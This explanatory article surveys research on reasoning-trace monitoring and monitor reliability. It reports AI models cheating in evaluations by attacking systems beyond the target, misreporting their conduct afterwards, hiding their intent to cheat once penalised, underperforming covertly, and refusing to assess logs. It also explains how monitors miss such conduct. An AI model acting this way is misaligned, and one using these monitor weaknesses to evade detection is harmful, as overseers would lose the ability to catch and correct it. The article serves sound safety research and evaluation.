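The refund assistant differs because it has reasonable grounds for either decision, so even a small influence from the threat can change which one it makes. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tested this kind of influence on seven reasoning models, presenting each irrelevant detail in two ways. In the explicit version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. In the implicit version, the same detail appeared as a casual aside. A monitor based on GPT-5, which had been told exactly which detail to look for, then checked the trace for signs of its influence.

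The monitor detected 60% to 94% of the explicit influences, because the models tended to repeat the secret instruction in their traces. Its detection rate for implicit influences was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third, and about the same in the fourth. The table gives the scores for implicit influence on the g-mean² scale, where flagging half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

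| Task | Example of an irrelevant detail | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | A remark that critics have faulted one airline's labour practices | 0.16 |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients or creative writing from 1 to 10 | The poet is vegan | 0.49 |
| Very hard multiple-choice questions | In the worked examples, the right answer always appears in the same position | 0.18 |
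| Writing code with a free choice of library | A concern about how a project treats its contributors | 0.81 |

Two of the scores are worse than random flagging because the monitor rarely flagged anything. For the Claude models, the monitor saw only summaries of the traces, as any customer's monitor would, so the raw traces may have contained some of the missing evidence.

Instructions meant to reduce bias made the problem worse. Duzan and Stickland added system prompts like those a developer might write, such as telling the model to concentrate on practical factors. In the everyday choices, detection fell from 16% to 5%, but the details still swayed the answers. A shop that told its assistant to ignore customers' threats could easily find that the traces stopped mentioning threats even though refunds still depended on them.

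Duzan and Stickland also tested the necessity argument by splitting a detail into a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. In one example, the first fact was which company operates the airline, the second was which company handles its baggage, and the third was how the baggage company treats its staff. The model had to reason in writing to connect them. Detection in the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%, so about half of the influences still went undetected.

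### Four levels of necessity

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that "necessary" covers too many situations. A model may need its trace to reach the answer but not to take account of the influence the monitor is looking for. They propose four levels of necessity, each stricter than the one before. In the table, a pass is one run of the network, which produces one token.

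| Level | What the model needs its trace for | How it might look in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The assistant could decide immediately, and the trace may only justify the decision |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The assistant needs to write out the dates and policy clauses, but the threat can tip the decision in a single pass at the end |
| 2 | Processing the influence, which can't act separately from the written work | The threat colours the way the assistant weighs each piece of evidence |
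| 3.m | At least *m* consecutive passes devoted mainly to the influence | The assistant has to work out from scattered remarks that the customer runs a popular review site |

Earlier demonstrations of omitted influences were all at level 0, according to Bürger and colleagues, while the experiments of Emmons and colleagues very probably reached level 3.m, leaving the levels in between untested.

To test them, the researchers run the model many times with a feature in the prompt and many times without it, and count how often it gives a chosen target answer. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of runs that give the target answer when the feature is present and the model writes a trace, and $p_{01}$ the share when the feature is absent and the model writes a trace. The excess fraction, a quantity borrowed from epidemiology, is

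$$R = \frac{\max(0,\ p_{11} - p_{01})}{p_{11}}$$

It is the same minimum share that OpenAI's monitorability tests attribute to a hint. Among the runs that gave the target answer with the feature present, at least a share $R$ must have involved the feature's influence. The researchers then measure the articulation rate $\pi$, the share of those runs whose traces actually use the feature in their reasoning. The monitorability score is

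$$M = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi}{R}\right)$$

Suppose the shop runs the headphones case 1,000 times with the review threat and 1,000 times without it. The assistant approves 600 refunds with the threat and 300 without, so $p_{11} = 0.60$, $p_{01} = 0.30$ and $R = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5$. The threat must have influenced at least 300 of the 600 approvals. If only 30 of the 600 traces (5%) list the threat as a consideration, the score is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and at least 270 influenced approvals had traces that omitted the threat.

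The true number could be higher, because the assistant might have relied on the threat in all 600 cases, including those where it would have found another reason to pay without the threat. $R$ is therefore a lower bound, and a score of 1 doesn't prove that the traces are complete.

The method can't identify which 270 traces are at fault. Deleting the threat from one approved case and running it again doesn't show whether the threat affected the decision, because models choose their words partly at random and their decisions vary from run to run. If the threat had no effect and the assistant approved 60% of such refunds regardless, a rerun would still reverse an approval 40% of the time. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because deleting a sentence slightly alters the odds of the next words, and the two runs can then diverge for reasons unrelated to the threat. Bürger and colleagues point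 out that two runs can even produce identical traces with the threat present and different decisions once it is removed. Under a rule based on reversals, the same text would then count as faithful in one case and unfaithful in the other. Their scores therefore apply to a model's traces on a kind of case, not to a single trace.

### Influences that pass through the trace unmentioned

To reach level 1, Bürger and colleagues needed tasks that a model could hardly ever get right without a trace, so they required the target answer, which was always the correct one, to have a probability below 1% when the model had to answer immediately. A yes-or-no refund decision would nearly always fail this test, since a guess is right half the time. They used three harder classification tasks: choosing among 10 thyroid conditions from a patient's record, among 48 illnesses from a medical interview, and among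 14 sports from an Olympic athlete's details. They sampled up to 2,000 traces for each version of a case and counted a feature only if it raised the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points.

A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the traces and recorded which features each one used in its reasoning. Repeating the patient's details at the start didn't count. The researchers checked 498 of its labels by hand and agreed with at least 93% of them in each of the three tasks.

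The clearest failures came from the thyroid task. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses in qualifying cases. A field recording whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning in the traces almost never used either one, so both scores were close to zero. In the interview task, the traces also left out much of the influence of sex and age. The researchers found failures in all four models they tested, which were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and two Gemma 4 models, the larger with 31 billion parameters.

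These failures could still have been at level 1, with the patient's sex changing the diagnosis only after the trace was written. To test this, the researchers took traces that Qwen3-8B had written without knowing the patient's sex and stopped each one once the model had settled on a diagnosis. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt, kept the model's internal record of the trace frozen, and made it answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the full effect, and the same test on the thyroxine field reproduced about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have acted while the model was writing the trace, which puts these failures at level 2 or above. The test covered only 13 and 14 patient records for the two features, all with the same thyroid condition.

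This is strong evidence against the idea that models omit only what they didn't need to think about, but it isn't evidence of dishonesty. The researchers suggest that the model may apply different normal ranges to men's and women's laboratory values without saying so, as a doctor might. The feature might also bias the reasoning slightly at many points, or the model might reason about it internally and write about something else. They couldn't tell which had happened.

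The scores rest on the assumption that a feature with a substantial, consistent effect is important enough for a trace to mention. They also measure only omissions, so a model that named every feature as an influence would get a perfect score. All the tasks were harmless, and the models were fairly small because the experiments already took about 5,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

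Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable at level 3.m if *m* is large enough, though they haven't tested this. METR's results support this prediction. Duzan and Stickland's results with scattered facts are harder to reconcile with it, since models needed written reasoning to connect the facts and the monitor still missed about half of the influences. Perhaps an unpleasant fact near a company's name can influence a model without the model working through the whole chain, in which case the influence never reached level 3.m. A developer who relies on the necessity argument would have to show that the specific misconduct requires extended written reasoning from the specific model, because a task that is hard overall may still include a bad decision that takes little reasoning.

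### Cheating with no written reasoning

The examples of patients' records and vegan poets are stand-ins for misconduct. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, examines actual cheating, though in simulated environments. It describes hacking tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set rules. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but all five did in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the target and probed the testing software for answers.

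The traces often gave no sign of the cheating. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, nothing in the reasoning indicated that the model was doing anything unauthorised. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the cheating action in 87% of its cases. It uses adaptive reasoning, so it decides for each action how much to write, if anything. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 475 runs per model, and Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of them, or about 43 runs, so the 87% figure could easily differ in a larger sample. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

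A monitor can at least detect an empty trace and apply a stricter check to the action, unless its software passes missing reasoning by default.

AISI could count these cases because its monitor read the models' actions as well as their traces, though the percentages leave out any cheating the monitor missed. A security alert, rather than trace reading, revealed one of the most serious attempts. AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model working on it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

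Some models also wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. The Decoder describes a case in which Sol questioned whether using a particular interface would break the rules, then chose a different prohibited action. A checkpoint that reads such a trace has a good chance of catching the plan if its monitor doesn't mistake the model's discussion of the rules for a decision to follow them.

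AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when a model reported the action accurately, it often said that the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. So a checkpoint gains little from a final question such as "Did you follow the instructions?" A model that misread the rules will sincerely answer yes, and although a "no" is useful, the checkpoint can't rely on getting one. It is safer to ask for facts that can be checked against the record of tool calls, such as which systems the model contacted.

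### Comparing answers instead of reading traces

A trace reader is most likely to miss an influence that takes the model little thought to act on and leaves it with an acceptable reason to give for its answer. Examples include a threat in a customer's message, a candidate's background, a familiar pattern in the examples and an assumption the model applies without stating it. Comparing enough of the model's answers gives better evidence of these influences than reading its traces. Secret instructions and clues that need decoding are easier to catch in a trace, because models tend to write about them.

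Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated such comparisons. Given a set of cases, such as loan applications, their software has a language model suggest features that might sway the decisions. For each feature, the software writes versions of the cases that differ in that feature and checks whether the decisions differ too. It starts with a small sample, drops unpromising features early, and corrects for the chance findings that come from making many comparisons. It reports a feature as an unverbalised bias if the effect is statistically significant and the traces don't cite the feature as a reason.

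Arcuschin and colleagues used software to test seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The software rediscovered biases involving gender, race, religion and ethnicity that researchers had previously found by hand. It also found new ones, including effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of the writing. A monitor reading the applications one at a time would have had little chance of finding these biases, because the reasons given for each decision didn't mention them.

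The shop could do the same with a file of old refund requests, adding a review threat to each or taking it out. The number of runs matters. If the true approval rates are 60% and 30%, the standard error of the measured difference with $n$ runs of each version is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.7}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45}{n}}$$

With ten runs of each, that is 21 percentage points, so a real gap of 30 points could easily be mistaken for chance. With 100 runs of each, it is under 7 points, and the gap is clear. Doing that many runs is reasonable for an occasional test but far too slow for every customer waiting for a reply.

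A comparison can find only the influence of features that a person or model chose to vary. It also doesn't show whether an influence is improper. The shop's policy has to determine that the order date should affect a refund and the threat should not. Once the shop knows that threats sway its assistant, it can remove them from the text the assistant uses to decide, or send those requests to staff. Either measure works on later requests even if the trace never mentions the threat.

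## How often is a checkpoint wrong, and how is that measured?

The shop can learn that threats sway its assistant by comparing hundreds of runs, but day to day it relies on a monitor that reads each response once and will sometimes be wrong. The chance that a flag is correct depends on the monitor's detection rate, its false-alarm rate and how rare the problem is, and rarity often matters most.

### What a flag means when the problem is rare

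Suppose an assistant writes 1,000,000 responses, of which 1,000 are bad. The monitor catches 900 of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. Staff then have 10,890 flags to read, and only about 8% of them are right. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% there would be 999 false alarms, and about 47% of the flags would be right. If $b$ is the share of responses that are bad, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

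$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

At the 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor leaves 989,110 responses unflagged, and 100 of those are bad, or about 1 in 9,900. Before the check, 1 in 1,000 responses was bad, so a response that passes is roughly ten times less likely to be bad. Fewer false alarms would hardly change this, but if the monitor detected only 50% of bad responses, about 1 in 2,000 unflagged responses would be bad.

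The next table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the rest.

| Share of responses that are bad | Flags that are right, 1% false-alarm rate | Flags that are right, 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

The top row is the least trustworthy because many test sets contain as many bad cases as good ones. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter, therefore also reports results assuming that 1%, 5% or 10% of cases are bad. Where the filter raised no false alarms, the paper uses the highest false-alarm rate compatible with the sample. This is sensible, since no false alarms in 100 harmless cases is still compatible with a rate of 3.7%. By the same method, a tester would need about 3,800 harmless cases with no false alarms to establish a rate below 0.1%.

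The share of outputs with a problem varies widely. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 1 violation in 2,100. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and of overstating success in about another 2%. The deception monitor for GPT-5 also targeted a fairly common problem, and 81% of its flags were right, according to AEI. If OpenAI measured that figure on traffic where about 2% of responses were deceptive, the false-alarm rate was around 0.4%. If the problem occurred in only 1 in 1,000 responses, about one in six of the same monitor's flags would be right.

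Published "false-positive rates" don't all measure the same thing. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses the term for the share of a system's flags that are clearly false when the system reads scientific papers with no planted errors. With a stricter prompt, GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell faster, from 131 to 69, so its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%. The rate also varied with the kind of flag. Panels judged 67% of the leading systems' mathematics flags on those papers false, compared with 3% of their flags about general issues.

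The choice of sound cases also affects the false-alarm rate. An agent that tried honestly and failed looks more like a cheat than one that succeeded, so *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes. A shop that tests its monitor only on routine refunds will probably underestimate the false-alarm rate.

### Where to set the threshold

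Many monitors give each response a score, and the checkpoint flags any response that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad responses but also flags more sound ones.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this tradeoff in a working product. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier decides whether its riskier commands may run. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, so it isn't a trace reader, but the same arithmetic applies. A quick first stage is told to block when in doubt, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first one blocks. The last row assumes, for illustration, that 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous.

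| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Blocks per 10,000 actions | About 9 right, 849 wrong | About 8 right, 40 wrong |

The second stage loses roughly one catch in ten but removes about 800 false alarms, a tradeoff most companies would accept. The 17% miss rate is imprecise, though, because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%.

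At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Anthropic makes this tolerable by telling the agent why an action was blocked, so that it can try another approach. A person gets involved after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The right threshold depends on what each error costs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through a system that drafts replies for customer-service staff, in which a monitor sends suspect drafts to a senior colleague. It assumes that a missed error costs $50 and a needless review $0.42. Reviewing a draft then pays off whenever its chance of being bad exceeds

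$$\frac{0.42}{50 + 0.42} \approx 0.8\%$$

At those prices, even the monitor whose flags are right 8% of the time is worth using, because its 900 catches save $45,000 and its 9,990 needless reviews cost about $4,200.

Flags must be right much more often if the software acts on them without a person involved. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested flags that make a model go back over its reasoning, which can also spoil a sound solution. For Llama-3.1-8B, between 56% and 59% of the flags had to be right before the intervention did more good than harm. In another case, a monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still help.

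Some companies set the number of cases a checkpoint can flag by how many their staff can read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent claimed success although the task had failed. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, a simple classifier based on word statistics found 72% of these runs while flagging only 10% of all runs, and half its flags were right. The best language-model judge found 13%, barely more than the 10% that random flagging would find. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when the agent sounded as if it had finished.

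Too many false alarms also wear out the people who read them. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands, including one clearly dangerous command that the experimenters had planted. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working on a mock project with nothing of their own at stake, so the shop's staff might do better, but a reviewer who has just cleared eleven false alarms in a row is still poorly prepared to judge the twelfth flag.

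### Counting the misses

False alarms are fairly easy to count because someone reads the flagged responses. Misses are harder to count because nobody reads the unflagged ones, and random sampling finds them slowly. In the example, a reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged responses would have a 90% chance of finding no misses, and finding ten would take about 99,000 readings. Reading only responses that scored just below the threshold would save time, but the reviewer would overlook bad responses that scored far below it.

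Another approach estimates the total number of bad responses from the flags. If the monitor flags a share $q$ of all responses, then

$$b = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

In the example, $q$ is 1.089%, and the formula correctly gives 0.1%. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, consider AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, even where they can't be relied on to catch every case. That is plausible for common problems, but for rare ones the formula is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the real rate in the example were 0.9% and the analyst assumed 1%, the estimated share of bad responses would be negative. The analyst also has to know the detection rate already.

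Developers test a monitor by planting bad cases and counting how many it flags. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reviews how OpenAI and Anthropic do this for the agents they use internally. Later filters can discard flagged transcripts, and GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags the planted ones but not how many then reach a person. If a monitor flags 90% of bad cases, a filter keeps 80% of those and reviewers recognise 70% of the bad cases they read, the whole process catches about half. GovAI wants companies to publish the figure for each stage, along with the share of outputs they monitor and the delay before detection.

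A planted case has a known answer, but it may not resemble the real thing. The published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode give an idea of how much the choice of cases matters. Besides Anthropic's own tests, they include a two-week exercise by Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, and an experiment with deliberately ambiguous tasks described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

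| Test cases | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 generated attempts to send private data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that staff had refused or that Anthropic flagged later | 17% |
| Tasks with an authorised target right beside an unauthorised one | 81% |

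Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but their order makes sense. Obvious danger is easy to catch, and the classifier does worst when the only question is whether the user agreed to this particular action. In most of the real misses Anthropic examined, the classifier likewise identified a command as destructive but accepted a vague request such as "Clean up the PR" as permission. In the shop, the equivalent mistake would be to treat a manager's approval of last week's refund as approval of today's. The classifier also raised false alarms on 19.8% of authorised actions in the ambiguous tasks, so a stricter threshold would not have solved the problem.

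Real cases raise no doubts about realism, but they are scarce and include only those that somebody noticed. Anthropic's 52 cases leave out any dangerous action that both the employee and a later check missed. After Anthropic had worked on the classifier, Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it would previously have missed, and missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught. This is decent evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared, but Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

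AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A good score on a standard test can therefore overstate how well a monitor would do against a model that is trying not to be caught.

Reports from staff or users provide a separate check. If employees report 50 bad sessions and the monitor had flagged 45 of them, its estimated detection rate is 90%. As with OpenAI's coding agents, the estimate is too high if people report only the obvious cases. User reports would also miss an improper $180 refund at the shop, because the customer who received it won't complain.

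### Errors that the monitor shares with the model

If the assistant treats March as having 30 days, a monitor built on the same model may well make the same mistake and pass the miscounted refund. Planted cases and a second reading by the same monitor may also miss the error, especially if another copy of the model wrote the test.

There is little direct evidence that models go easier on models from the same company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR had to rely on AI to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts they left behind. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, also an OpenAI model, would "often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. This doesn't show that the shared developer was the cause, because a model from another company might be just as easily persuaded. Hall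 and Thompson have begun to study the question.

Anthropic has evidence that an agent's own account can mislead a monitor. Its auto mode classifier did worse on the real cases when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic thinks the shorter record, without these, is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the verdict. This result conflicts with the general finding that more evidence helps, and it is a reason to test a monitor with and without the trace rather than assume the trace helps. Anthropic describes blocking based on actions and reading the reasoning as complementary.

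There is better evidence on errors that monitors share. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate 2,904 coding sessions for severity from 1 to 10. Apollo had inserted a failure into each session, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. The models' rating errors correlated at up to 0.78 within the Claude family and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Gemini models showed no comparable pattern.

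To see what such a correlation could do, take two monitors that each miss 10% of bad responses. If their misses are independent, both miss the same response 1% of the time. With a correlation $\rho$ between the misses and a miss rate $m$ for each, the share is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m) = 0.01 + 0.78 \times 0.09 \approx 8\%$$

The second monitor would then catch hardly anything that the first one missed. Apollo's figure is for severity ratings, so the correlation between outright misses could differ. Suppose instead that the two monitors are independent. If either can raise a flag, the detection rate in the original example rises to 99%, but false alarms nearly double and under 5% of flags are correct. If both must flag a case, about 89% of flags are correct, but the detection rate falls to 81%.

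Apollo found that averaging the ratings of different models nearly always beat asking one model several times, because repetition evens out a model's random errors but not its bias. All the best combinations used models from more than one company, and two cheap models often did better than one expensive model. However, the best group of three had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the reference ratings, only slightly above the best single model's 0.90. Apollo also chose and scored those groups on the same data, which favours them. The reference ratings themselves came from other language models, so some of the measured accuracy may only be agreement among models.

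Changing the monitor also means resetting the threshold. In one of Apollo's sessions, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and altered live data. The reference severity was 8. Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, Opus 4.8 a 5 and GPT-5.5 a 7, so a checkpoint that flags everything from 7 up would have caught it only with GPT-5.5 as the monitor.

A stronger monitor often helps. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, the more capable monitor was better at telling cheating from honest failure. Hall and Thompson's strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging in a set of labelled logs, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a million responses would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to assess the logs, so a company that upgrades its monitor should check that the new model will carry out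 the assessments.

### Testing monitors from outside

Developers mostly choose the test cases for their own monitors and decide which results to publish. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), an audit by METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions, and the auditors have not verified the company's fixes.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) sets out Apollo's proposal for regular outside testing. Independent evaluators would work inside a developer and try to confirm or refute specific claims about its monitors. The first claim, coverage, is that monitors run everywhere the developer uses its agents. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases it checks but runs on only 70% of the traffic catches 63% overall, and testing the monitor alone would not reveal the shortfall.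 The second claim, capability, is that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which an AI runs on the developer's systems outside the developer's control. The third claim is that the monitors can be trusted, which is not guaranteed because developers often build them from their own internal models.

The proposal covers detection and disclosure but not sandboxes or blocking, so it would not show whether a checkpoint stops a refund in time. Access also doesn't solve the problem of making test cases realistic, although evaluators who can see real traffic can better judge how realistic the cases are. Apollo also builds monitors, so it has some stake in how developers measure them.

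In a first trial, now under way, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). One of their four questions is whether reasoning relevant to subverting oversight would be detectable. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* instead recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but argues that it provides less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders should at least learn which parts of the monitoring Apollo could not examine.

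## Will reasoning traces stay informative as models and training change?

Apollo's pilot will test OpenAI's monitors on OpenAI's current models. The next model may write different traces, and an unchanged monitor that used to work well can then lose much of its evidence. Training can teach a model to leave out the revealing parts, and a more capable model may need less written reasoning.

### When verdicts become rewards

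A developer can use a checkpoint that catches cheating to train the model, by taking away reward whenever the monitor flags a trace. OpenAI tried this on a coding model. According to Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a little of this training made the model both more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing down its intent to cheat, so the monitor missed nearly all of the cheating.

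For example, suppose the model faces a task it can't solve honestly. It earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 2 for each flag.

| What the model does | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that it can't do the task | 0% | 0 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 90% | 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 5% | 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.9 |

Without the penalty, cheating earns 1 point whether or not the model hides its plan. With the penalty, hiding the plan earns 1.7 points more than revealing it. A harsher penalty is a poor remedy because it would have to exceed 20 points per flag before admitting failure earned more than cheating with a hidden plan. At 20 points, a false-alarm rate of 1% would reduce the model's reward for honest success by a fifth.

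Early in such training, the model probably does little silent cheating, so the penalty mostly moves it from open cheating to honest work. That may be why a small amount helped. The number of flags also falls in the second phase, when the model shifts to silent cheating, so a developer who watches only the flags can't tell when that phase has begun. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest accepting a "monitorability tax", which means leaving the trace out of the reward and giving up whatever improvement it would have brought.

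Blocking a response doesn't train the model, so a checkpoint that only blocks is safe in this respect. But its verdicts may later be used to select training data. Suppose the shop has 100 old conversations in which the assistant paid an improper refund. The trace shows that the refund was improper in 80 of them, and the checkpoint flagged 72 of those 80 but none of the other 20. If the shop now trains its assistant further on the conversations that passed, the training data will include 28 improper refunds. In 20 of those 28 (71%), the trace doesn't show the problem, compared with 20% of the original 100. Training on them could unintentionally teach the assistant to leave such problems out of its trace.

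Staff can cause a milder version of the problem by rewriting the assistant's instructions until the flags stop. Duzan and Stickland saw much the same effect when they added prompts to reduce bias, as the monitor found fewer influences even though the influences persisted.

### Pressure that nobody intended

OpenAI has a policy against grading traces in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. A new automated system had found that some training runs for released models graded traces. This affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5.

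OpenAI's analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, though the company couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy and began improving the internal processes meant to enforce it. The result is mildly reassuring about small amounts of grading but less so about controls, because the mistake persisted through several releases before anyone noticed. Such a mistake is easy to make because it only requires giving a grading program the whole transcript instead of the answer alone.

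Some training that deliberately shapes traces is probably harmless. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language graded the trace's form and made it easier to read. Rewards for brevity are more worrying. Developers use them because long traces are expensive, but Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that this kind of training also removes reasoning that a monitor needs.

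Even a grader that reads only answers can shape the trace. In reinforcement learning, a good score makes both the answer and the reasoning that led to it more likely. If a grader marks down any answer that mentions the goodwill code, and traces that discuss the code tend to lead to such answers, training will favour traces that don't discuss it. The same network also writes both the trace and the answer, so a habit it learns for answers can spread to traces.

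Training can also make traces more informative. When writing out the steps helps a model solve a hard problem, rewarding correct answers favours traces that contain those steps. Earlier work had reported that traces became more monitorable in the early stages of training on problems with checkable answers. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested this across several model families and kinds of training data. They found that the gain was not universal and depended heavily on the data, particularly its diversity. Rewarding only the answers is therefore a sensible policy, but it gives only weak assurance that traces will be informative, so a developer still has to measure this after training.

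### How well can a model control its trace?

To keep a plan out of its trace, a model would need some control over what it writes there. In March 2026 this requirement looked like a serious obstacle. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a set of more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary test problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to reason only in lowercase, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. Controllability is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

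Thirteen models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding didn't cause the low scores. Larger models did somewhat better, and longer reasoning reduced compliance. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score only slightly. The score of one small model, OLMo-3-7B, fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

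OpenAI concluded that control over traces was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but admitted that it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It called the test a "canary", meaning an early warning, and the warning came within six months.

| Test | Earlier models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%; GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% | 60.9% |
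| AISI, separate test | GPT-5.6 Sol 48% | 93% |

The rows come from different tests, so Sol's two scores differ widely, but Astra is far ahead in both. In AISI's test, as in OpenAI's earlier one, control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning. AISI also found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than its predecessors'. Readers can generally follow it, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning.

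Obeying a harmless instruction about lowercase letters is very different from hiding a plan. The March study acknowledges that an ideal test would use models with harmful goals of their own, and that it used instructions as a substitute. OpenAI ran a closer test by telling Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and, in one version, to avoid detection as well. In that version, a monitor looking specifically for underperformance in the trace caught less than 11% of Astra's but nearly all of Sol's. Astra didn't conceal anything in this test when OpenAI only mentioned the monitor. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform covertly.

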